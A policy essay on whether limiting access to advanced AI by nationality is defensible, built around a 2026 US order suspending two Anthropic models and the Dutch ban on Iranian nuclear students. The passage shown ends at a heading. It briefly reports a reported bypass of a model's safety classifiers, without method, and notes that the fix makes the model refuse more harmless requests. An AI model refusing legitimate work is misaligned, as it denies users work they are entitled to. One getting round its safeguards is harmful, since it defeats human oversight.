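# Is restricting access to advanced AI by nationality morally defensible?

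## What a nationality limit on AI is and how to judge one

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to cut off every foreign national from two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all its customers. The order was an unusually blunt nationality limit, which is a rule that gives or refuses access to a technology based on a person's citizenship, the country a user is in, or the home country of a company or its owner.

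Governments impose such limits mainly through export law, and AI companies write others into their terms of service. They usually justify the limits on security grounds, fearing that a hostile state, or someone working for one, will use a powerful model to break into computer systems or to build a rival model. But the limits also deny a useful tool to many people who intend no harm, because of where they were born, where they live or who owns their employer. These are different grounds for exclusion, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the others.

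### Export control and its vocabulary

An export control is a law that requires government permission before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign places or people. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use items, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, a precision machine tool can shape turbine blades or missile parts. Governments publish lists of such items, with the technical specifications at which an exporter needs a licence. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes additional "catch-all" controls, which cover unlisted items bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

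List-based controls work best on products with a narrow purpose, so they fit AI badly. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, has so many uses that the same model can repair a company's code and search it for vulnerabilities to attack. Unlisted software usually needs a licence only if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item. Brockmann thinks governments could not cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

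Software in the public domain is generally exempt, which matters for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw access later. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, answers requests over the internet and can refuse any of them, so limits on use can be enforced mostly on closed models. The United States briefly had a control on the weights of certain closed models, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, and formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

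US law also counts some conversations as exports. Under the deemed export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* justifies this by arguing that no way of passing on technical know-how is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. The rule covers students, tourists, researchers and visiting sailors. Many non-citizens fall outside it, because it does not apply to permanent residents or to people with refugee status or asylum. If a firm outside the US shares American technology with an employee from another country, BIS's *Deemed exports* calls this a "deemed re-export".

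It is unclear how far these rules apply to everyday chatbot use. The legal text in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* covers the release of technology or source code but excludes object code, the compiled program that a computer runs. A chatbot user gets answers but normally doesn't see the model's source code or weights. But *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns employers that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee uses an office tool that sends requests to a controlled model in the background.

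The main alternative to excluding whole groups is vetted access, in which someone checks each person or organisation, and their intended use, before granting access. Export licensing often works this way already, since an official can approve one applicant from a country and refuse another.

### Four kinds of limit

A citizenship limit, like a visa requirement, depends on a person's passport. The June 2026 order was a limit of this kind, and it covered foreigners both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Such limits differ in which citizenship counts. For dual-use technology, US officials go by the country where a person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence, but for military technology they consider every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

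Location limits depend on where the user is. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is open to people "physically located" in a supported place, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. The list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* includes France and leaves out Iran, China and Russia. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* also includes France and leaves out those three, and it warns that people who use the service from unsupported places may lose their accounts. Ethiopia is on OpenAI's list but not Anthropic's, which suggests that company policy, and not only the law, affects who gets access.

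US sanctions on Iran depend on residence, which is closely related to location. OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces them, tells banks in *Iran Sanctions* to ask whether a customer is ordinarily resident in Iran. Sanction Law, a sanctions practice, complains in *You Talking to Me?* (2025) that nervous businesses keep mistaking the residence test for a ban on Iranian citizens.

An ownership limit restricts access according to who controls a company. Many countries have long had such rules for airlines and broadcasters. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed the company's services to any business, wherever it operates, in which firms based in unsupported regions hold more than half the shares, directly or through intermediaries. For advanced AI chips, guidance from BIS (2026) applies a related test, requiring a licence when the buyer or its ultimate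 parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Neither rule depends on the nationality of the staff, so a German working for a Chinese-owned company in Munich is restricted even though a Chinese citizen working for a German-owned competitor there is not.

Country groups are lists that governments draw up to treat many states alike. In BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, France is in group A:5, which receives favourable treatment, and Iran is in group E:1, for countries that the United States regards as supporters of terrorism. Rules that use these groups also need a test, such as a shipment's destination or an employee's citizenship, to connect a person or company to a listed country.

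Governments also move countries between groups for reasons that have little to do with how individuals behave. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) records the Emirates' promotion to group A:5 in July 2026. Officials cited military partnership, investment in the United States and the country's own export controls. Under a vetting scheme that came with the promotion, Emirati companies must apply for approval, and BIS weighs each one's track record and ability to comply.

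Actual rules often combine these tests. A chip rule in the Federal Register (January 2026) combines a location limit with an ownership limit. It requires exporters to list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of them.

The differences are easier to see in a single case, such as an engineer who is an Iranian citizen, lives in Paris and works for an American firm.

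| Limit | Her position | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship (the June 2026 order) | No access, like every other foreigner | Becoming a US citizen |
| Location (the Claude and ChatGPT lists) | Access | A visit to her family in Iran |
| Ownership (Anthropic's 2025 rule) | Access through her employer | A job with a Chinese-owned company |
| Country group (US rules on controlled technology) | Treated as French if she has permanent residence in France, otherwise as Iranian | Gaining or losing that residence |

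The bottom row follows from BIS's example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, whom exporters may treat as British. If the engineer has only a temporary permit, sharing controlled technology with her counts as exporting it to Iran. Even then, her office may not need a licence. Under BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*, an organisation outside the United States that may hold the technology can share it with a regular employee of another nationality if it guards against leaks and meets one of several further conditions. One such condition is screening the employee for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, which include Iran. The regulation states that nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access".

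This is a notable concession from the agency that runs the deemed export rule. But substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or salary there, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. Read literally, that last criterion could count against an Iranian who phones her parents, so the screen depends more on nationality than it first appears to.

### Four views of what people owe to foreigners

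Disputes over particular limits rest on an older dispute about whether principles of justice apply across borders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *International Distributive Justice* starts from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which Rawls worked out principles for a single society and left others to ask whether they hold for the world.

Cosmopolitanism is the view that every person deserves equal moral concern, whatever their country. Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), argued that trade and investment connect countries closely enough for Rawls's principles of distribution to apply globally. Thomas Pogge focuses on institutions. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) summarises his position as the view that people who gain from global arrangements that produce excessive inequality ought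 to work to reform them.

Luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for people to be worse off because of facts they did not choose, and place of birth is an obvious candidate. Simon Caney, in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005), argued that nobody should have worse opportunities because of their nationality. Kok-Chor Tan's version, in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck* (2012), targets institutions that turn accidents of birth into social advantages. Both writers are also cosmopolitans.

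Statism about justice is the view that people have demanding duties of equality only toward those who share their state. In *The Problem of Global Justice*, Nagel (2005) argues that these duties arise from a legal order that coerces its citizens and also acts in their name. He holds that duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights extend beyond that order. Rawls reached a similar conclusion in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he argued that well-ordered societies should help burdened ones establish decent institutions but did not require equality between them afterwards.

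Compatriot priority is the view that a state may, or must, put its own people's interests ahead of outsiders' to some degree. Goodin's *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988) derives this priority from general duties that everyone owes to everyone. It argues that states are a convenient way to divide up those duties, which leaves a duty towards people whom no state protects, such as refugees. David Miller's *On Nationality* (1995) treats the priority as more fundamental, basing it on the value of belonging to a nation.

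### Five questions for any nationality limit

Whichever of these views someone holds, they need facts to judge a particular limit. A cosmopolitan can accept a limit that protects people everywhere from a serious danger, and even a firm believer in compatriot priority has no reason to support one that protects nobody. Five questions cover most of what matters.

1. How grave and likely is the harm? What counts is the harm that access would add. If an attacker can do the same damage with an open-weight model, shutting foreigners out of a closed one prevents very little.

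2. How well does nationality track that harm? Nationality usually serves as a proxy, an easily seen trait that stands in for a hidden one such as the intent to do damage. Suppose that one foreign user in 50,000 would misuse a model, against one domestic user in 100,000. A passport check then picks out a group with double the risk, and still turns away 49,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. Ownership limits need a different test, because their defenders worry about compulsion more than intent. Anthropic argues that companies under Chinese control may have to hand over data or help the intelligence services whatever their employees would prefer.

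3. Is there a less restrictive alternative, a measure that gives similar protection while excluding fewer people or costing them less? Vetting individuals is the obvious one. It takes time and intrudes on privacy, and it may miss a careful spy, so its mere existence does not show that a broader limit is unjustified.

4. Who gains, and who bears the cost? The gain may be safety for everyone, or it may be a commercial lead for the restricting country. Costs can fall on the excluded, on their colleagues and on people who would have benefited from their work. It also matters whether someone loses only the use of a technology or any share in what it produces, since a person can benefit from a drug without ever touching the model that helped to design it.

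5. Did those affected have a say, a reason or an appeal? Foreigners cannot vote in the state that restricts them, and US export law offers few substitutes. The Federal Register notice on the Emirates points out that such rules are exempt from the usual requirements of advance notice and public comment. BIS did invite comments on its November 2026 chip rule, for 60 days after the rule had taken effect. As for reasons, Anthropic reported that the letter of 12 June contained no specific details of the government's security concern.

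## The June 2026 US order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

The letter of 12 June came ten days after the Trump administration promised AI companies light regulation. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their strongest models for government inspection before release. The order declared that the United States was not creating a licensing regime for AI models, according to Insurance Journal (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a classified threshold determines which models qualify.

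Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

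Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around those safeguards, and the government learned of it. Accounts of the next few hours conflict. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken seriously the request to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

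Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm that Friday. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere, use either model, and it risked criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A phone number or internet address gives some evidence of a customer's location, but not of their nationality. Many people also use the models through an employer's account or another company's cloud service. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

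Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, after weighing "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up in the wrong hands (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reported that the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

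### The legal instrument

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without a new regulation. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

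The ban covered fewer people than the phrase "any foreign national" suggests, because it exempted permanent residents, as the deemed export rule does. It did cover organisations incorporated abroad. On paper, a French engineer in San Francisco could have kept using Fable 5 with a green card but not with a work visa.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm's lawyers think the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but they know of no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for every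 foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

The order also treated chatbot use as an export, which is doubtful because users never see a model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as a release of it. Three earlier BIS opinions, still on its website, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

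The government's likely answer is that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay considers this argument weak, since engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". On one reading, an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That reading gives the government a reason to control particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, officials would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

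### How dangerous was the reported flaw?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only after the company refused. This alarm would have been reasonable if the safeguards had failed completely, because Fable 5 would then have offered the public the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

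Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. In its later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same software weaknesses that Amazon's report said Fable 5 had found. A Chinese intelligence officer shut out of Fable 5 could therefore have got the same help from a Chinese model. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness.

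Anthropic had a product to sell, so its tests deserve some caution. However, the government published no contrary findings, and according to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. On the public evidence, the reported flaw added very little to what an attacker could already do. But officials did not have Anthropic's test results on the afternoon of 12 June, and the best defence of the order depends partly on what they knew then.

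### Passports and danger

Three days after the order was issued, legal scholars Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov fiercely criticized it in *Banned From the Future* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They accept that such models are dangerous and that a state may worry about them, but they argue that citizenship is a bad tool for managing the danger, which lies in what a model can do and how someone misuses it. A malicious American can misuse a model as easily as any foreigner, and a French safety researcher at Anthropic threatens nobody. Rival models were also gaining the same abilities, so checking documents could not contain those abilities for long. Abiri and Kochenov would instead rely on stronger safeguards, monitoring, vetted access for dangerous uses, and an open process based on facts.

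Abiri and Kochenov also place the order in a long history of citizenship as a caste system, which they say has now turned against the Europeans who helped to create it. This part is less convincing. A rule can resemble older injustices and still be right in an emergency, and the deemed export rule has affected European engineers in American industry for decades. But their central point holds up well here. Citizenship of a hostile state might be a weak proxy for risk, but the order did not use even that, because it treated Canadians and Russians alike.

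The order's defenders can argue that the government had to act quickly and that export law was the power it had. Congress has never passed a law setting out when officials may recall an AI model, and the executive order of 2 June was voluntary. On this account, citizenship mattered only because export law is about foreigners, so defenders don't have to claim that foreigners are more likely to be criminals. The reported phone calls fit this reading, since officials first wanted Fable 5 withdrawn from everyone.

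This is a fair explanation of why the order took the form it did, but anyone who accepts it concedes most of what Abiri and Kochenov argue. If the aim was to withdraw the model from everyone, singling out foreigners added no protection, and the order worked only because Anthropic could not block foreigners alone. If officials expected Americans to keep their access, they were willing to leave a supposed cyber weapon available to any American criminal.

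A better argument is that foreigners are harder to punish. If someone in Ohio attacks a hospital's computers, American police can search their home and prosecutors can bring charges, but they can do very little to an intelligence officer in St Petersburg. Two people with identical intentions may therefore pose different risks, because the threat of punishment deters only one of them. This answers the point about the malicious American, but it depends on where people are and whether their governments cooperate with the United States, and nationality is a poor guide to both. Police can arrest a Korean student in Boston as easily as an American one, but they can't arrest an American living in Moscow. The argument therefore supports restricting access by location, with exceptions for friendly countries. Anthropic's list of supported countries was already such a limit.

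The government's case is strongest while the danger is uncertain. When the possible harm is grave and engineers can learn more within days, a short pause may be right even if the danger turns out to be small, because a company can switch a model back on but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls as an under secretary of commerce, doubts every available option. He argues that loose controls let military rivals acquire dangerous technology, while strict ones cost American firms revenue and encourage buyers to look elsewhere. He also warns that no technical fix is ever permanent, which counts against just trusting Anthropic to patch the model.

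The pause hampered cybersecurity defenders, who use these models to find weaknesses before attackers do. A group of cybersecurity executives and experts argued that the ban could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). The government also caused some of the uncertainty itself. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that officials acted before they could have set up the testing process the executive order called for. A few days' pause while engineers examined the flaw would still have been defensible, but uncertainty about the safeguards was a reason to pause Fable 5 for everyone, since the safeguards would fail for American and foreign users alike.

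### Foreign staff and allied users

None of these arguments applies to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Those in the United States were as subject to American law as their colleagues. Checking their status was not a problem either, because American employers must verify that the people they hire may work. The worldwide shutdown treated everyone outside the company alike, but inside it the order let American staff keep using the models and barred foreign colleagues who had helped build them. Rozenshtein noted that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

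Staff raise a security concern that customers do not. An employee may be able to copy a model's weights or use a version without safeguards, so an insider under pressure from a foreign government could do great damage. That is a reason to check individuals according to what they can access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes light checks for most employees, a closer look at the foreign contacts of those who test models for dangerous abilities, and the most rigorous scrutiny for the few who could move the weights. Helping to build a model doesn't give an engineer a permanent right to use it, but it does make it unfair to shut her out overnight, when nobody has questioned her conduct, while an American hired last week keeps access.

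Lutnick partly conceded the point in his letter of 26 June, which exempted foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. So for four days, foreign engineers at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but were formally still barred from Fable 5.

Users in allied countries were also poor targets for the order. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers who are Canadian and work from Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The regulation on military intelligence applies to a short list of countries that does not include Canada. The risk that a Russian agent might open an account in Toronto is a reason for better identity checks everywhere,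 since the same agent might open one in Chicago.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The lack of hostile intent matters when judging the officials, but users still lost access, and allies learned that Washington could do the same again.

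In practice, allies waited longer than Americans for the partial return of Mythos 5. American organisations got the model back on 26 June, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners. A believer in compatriot priority could defend this on the grounds that a state has a special duty to protect its own hospitals and power stations. That defence would be strong if the model were in short supply, like vaccine doses in a pandemic, but an American bank loses nothing when a British bank uses the same software. Officials' time for vetting was scarce, which could justify putting Americans first for a few days but not for long.

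### Secret reasons

The letter contained no reasons beyond the laws it cited, and Anthropic said that officials described the reported flaw only verbally. Anthropic's customers got no warning. The company got some in the phone calls that afternoon, although the two sides disagree about how much officials told it.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked for the missing reasons in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They wanted to know the factual basis for the order, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide. Members of Congress did not have these basic facts about a legal restriction six days after it took effect.

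There is good reason not to publish a way around a model's safeguards, since that would help attackers, but this doesn't justify withholding the details from the company that has to repair them. Officials could also have briefed Congress privately, and the House members offered to attend a classified meeting. The government could have told the public what kind of danger was involved, explained why it considered foreign users a particular concern and set a date for review without revealing the method.

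Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. When Anthropic and others examined the Amazon report, Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same results. Officials should have wanted to know that before keeping a worldwide ban in place. Published reasons would also have helped answer suspicions of favouritism, since Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but without published standards, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment.

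The lack of an appeal was hardest on foreigners. The letter directed Anthropic to apply for a licence, so a user in Canada or Kenya depended on the company to apply and on Commerce to agree. Americans could at least complain to their representatives. Legion's lawsuit gave its Canadian developers an indirect route to a judge, but only because they worked for an American company that could sue over its own losses.

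An emergency can justify acting before a hearing, just as a health inspector may close a restaurant in the afternoon and listen to the owner the next morning. But the June order lacked a prompt review with evidence that Anthropic could contest and a way for excluded users to be heard. Officials can hold strong powers over AI models under published rules. RUSI contrasts the executive order of 2 June, which has a classified threshold, with the European Union's AI Act, which sets out in law when officials can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a transparent statutory process governs it.

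### What changed before the order was lifted

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster reports of attempts to defeat its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick credited Anthropic with steps to address the risks, according to *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026).

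None of the measures Anthropic announced concerned nationality. It did not introduce passport checks or restrict its foreign staff, and the new classifier applies equally to users in the US and abroad. Anthropic and its partners also drafted a scale for judging how serious a method of bypassing safeguards is, which does not include the user's citizenship. The scale is based on how much the method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

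This is strong evidence for Abiri and Kochenov, because the government accepted a solution that dealt with the model's behaviour and left every foreigner's status unchanged. Defenders could reply that the order was only meant as a temporary way to make a reluctant company negotiate. It may well have worked that way, but then officials were using the access of millions of foreigners, who had done nothing to deserve it, as leverage in a dispute with an American company. A direct order to suspend Fable 5 until Anthropic fixed it would have applied the same pressure more honestly, if Congress had given officials that power.

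### Foreign researchers at American AI companies

Officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, according to The Information, as cited by Just Security. Industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order, but the letter to Anthropic then did much the same thing at one company. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that a general rule like this could make it unprofitable, or even illegal, to develop frontier models in the United States, because so many foreigners work on them.

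Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology quoted in Just Security. This overstates how many people a ban would affect, since some are now citizens or permanent residents. A ban would still seriously harm the industry. China is actively recruiting the same people, so a ban meant to keep American know-how from China could send some of it there.

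The government has also signaled support for alternatives to a nationality ban. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build security partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users whom the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Approval does not depend on nationality, though the arrangement raises its own questions about who gets approved.

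The proposal to bar foreign researchers seems to have gone no further by December 2026. The Commerce Department's main new rule of the autumn, which took effect on 19 November, covers advanced chips and data centres that rent out computing power. Morrison Foerster describes its tests as based on countries and company headquarters. But Lutnick kept the authority behind the June order when he withdrew it, so a foreign researcher at an American AI company could still lose access to her own work within an afternoon.

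## The Dutch ban on Iranian students in nuclear courses, 2008 to 2012

Between 2010 and 2012, three Dutch courts considered whether a state may keep people of one nationality away from dangerous knowledge, a narrower version of the question that the June 2026 order raised. Since July 2008 the Netherlands had barred Iranian nationals from five nuclear sites and from specialised courses that might help Iran build nuclear weapons or missiles. A student, a doctoral researcher and a professor, all with both Dutch and Iranian citizenship, sued the state and won in every court.

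### What the rule barred

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wijziging Sanctieregeling Iran 2007* (2008), an amendment to the country's sanctions on Iran, contained two bans. One barred all Iranian nationals, with no exemptions, from five sites and their databases: the plants of the uranium enrichment company Urenco, the research reactors at Delft and Petten, the Borssele power station and the national store for radioactive waste. The other made it a crime to give Iranians specialised training in nine fields unless the education minister granted an exemption. The fields included rocket fuels and the enrichment of uranium by laser, but also parts of metallurgy and vacuum technology. Bachelor's courses stayed open because the ministry thought them too general to be dangerous.

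Both bans covered refugees from Iran and people who also held a Dutch passport. The ministry admitted that Iran's government would not obviously benefit from what such people learned, and this was one reason it offered exemptions. But the site ban had no exemptions. Nasser Kalantar, the professor in the lawsuit, had worked as a nuclear physicist at the University of Groningen since 1993. UKrant's *Kalantar is waiting for the apology* reports that he was no longer welcome at meetings in Petten. According to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012), the University of Twente went beyond the law and for a time refused all students from Iran, arguing that it could not keep them out of open lectures.

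Iranian nationality also passes from father to child, and Iran rarely lets its citizens renounce it. The ban could therefore apply to someone because of their father's nationality, even if they had spent their whole adult life in the Netherlands.

### The state's defence and the Khan case

The government relied on Resolution 1737, which the UN Security Council adopted on 23 December 2006. Paragraph 17 calls on all states to "exercise vigilance and prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its means of delivering nuclear weapons. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011), the foreign minister, Uri Rosenthal, told parliament that the Dutch distinction followed directly from the resolution, since the resolution named a nationality. The government also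 argued that the ban was aimed at particular Iranians who might pass on knowledge, not at Iranians as a group.

The best evidence for the government's fear is a theft in the Netherlands. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam laboratory that did work for Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating secret German designs for centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to separate the rare form used in bombs. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers, and his work there helped the country build its bomb. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran. Iran's first centrifuges were derived from the designs he took, so Dutch ministers had good reason to worry about who entered Urenco's plants.

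The case also shows why governments are so cautious about teaching. In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage. An appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds, but neither decision could have taken back what he knew. The developer of a closed AI model has more control over a dangerous user than a professor has over a former student, because the developer can cut off the user's access.

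But Khan's case is weaker support for a nationality ban than it seems. Pakistan was an American ally that had barely begun its weapons programme in 1972, so a list of dangerous nationalities drawn up that year would probably have left it out. Khan's employer let him visit Almelo within days of his arrival, although he lacked the required clearance. Dutch officials also had evidence about Khan himself, so they did not need to rely on his nationality. His colleague Frits Veerman became suspicious and reported him, and security officials were watching him before he left. The former prime minister Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that the CIA had asked them not to arrest him.

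A ban on foreigners would also have missed Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had known Khan since their student days in Delft. Slebos supplied Pakistan with equipment for years, and Dutch courts convicted him of illegal exports in 1985 and 2005.

### Why the state lost

The district court in The Hague ruled against the government on 3 February 2010. It found that the state could carry out the resolution without distinguishing between Iranians and other people. According to a passage from the judgment quoted on Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on nuclear energy, the distinction lacked an "objective and reasonable justification". The rule therefore violated the general prohibition of discrimination in Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

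The government appealed and meanwhile softened the rule. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2010) dropped the site ban, on the grounds that visiting a reactor had too little to do with the teaching the resolution covered. Although it also specified that officials would judge each applicant individually and that anyone they refused could appeal, only Iranians had to apply.

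The appeal court upheld the judgment on 26 April 2011. According to the claimants' press release, *Gerechtshof* (2011), the court held that the resolution had never called for the exclusion of one population group, and that the stigma had reduced the claimants' chances of scientific work. It also found the exclusion ineffective, and said that if the state wanted to protect its secrets better, it should take measures that applied to everybody. This is the winning side's summary, but the Supreme Court took a similar view on 14 December 2012, holding that the Netherlands could comply with the sanctions without treating Iranians differently. The state had said this was impossible, but DutchNews reported that the court found this claim "unconvincing" because other countries had managed it. Univers (2012), the newspaper of Tilburg University, added that the rule conflicted with the ban on discrimination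 in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judges' reasoning is persuasive. If everyone needs permission to study rocket re-entry, Iranians need it too, and the state has done what paragraph 17 calls for. The resolution set a goal without specifying how to meet it. Behnam Taebi, a spokesman for the Iranian students, made much the same point when the ban began. He told Expatica, in *Iranian students take Dutch state to court*, that the students objected to the government's interpretation of the resolution, not the resolution itself.

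The state also argued that duties under the UN Charter take priority over other treaties. The Supreme Court decided that Dutch courts could still fully review how the government carried out those duties. Marjolein Busstra argues in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference* (Busstra, 2014) that the judges followed two European courts too readily and gave too little reasoning of their own. Busstra worked for the foreign ministry, which had lost the case, but the criticism is serious, because sanctions would have little effect if every national court could set them aside. It has less force here because the Netherlands could both obey the Security Council and treat its residents equally.

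The rulings formally applied only to the three claimants, and the government at first kept enforcing the rule against other Iranians. In February 2013 it was still affecting other academics, according to DutchNews' *The Netherlands continues to discriminate against Iranian students* (2013). That May the education minister, Jet Bussemaker, told parliament that thirteen people had asked for an exemption, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jasper van Dijk (SP) en Van Meenen (D66)* (2013). Four turned out not to need one, two received one and seven did not. Bussemaker saw no reason to apologise or pay compensation.

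So officials refused seven of the nine people whose cases they had to decide. The numbers are too small to show whether the refusals reflected careful judgment or a general suspicion of Iranians, and they leave out students who saw the rule and never applied.

### Judging people by group averages

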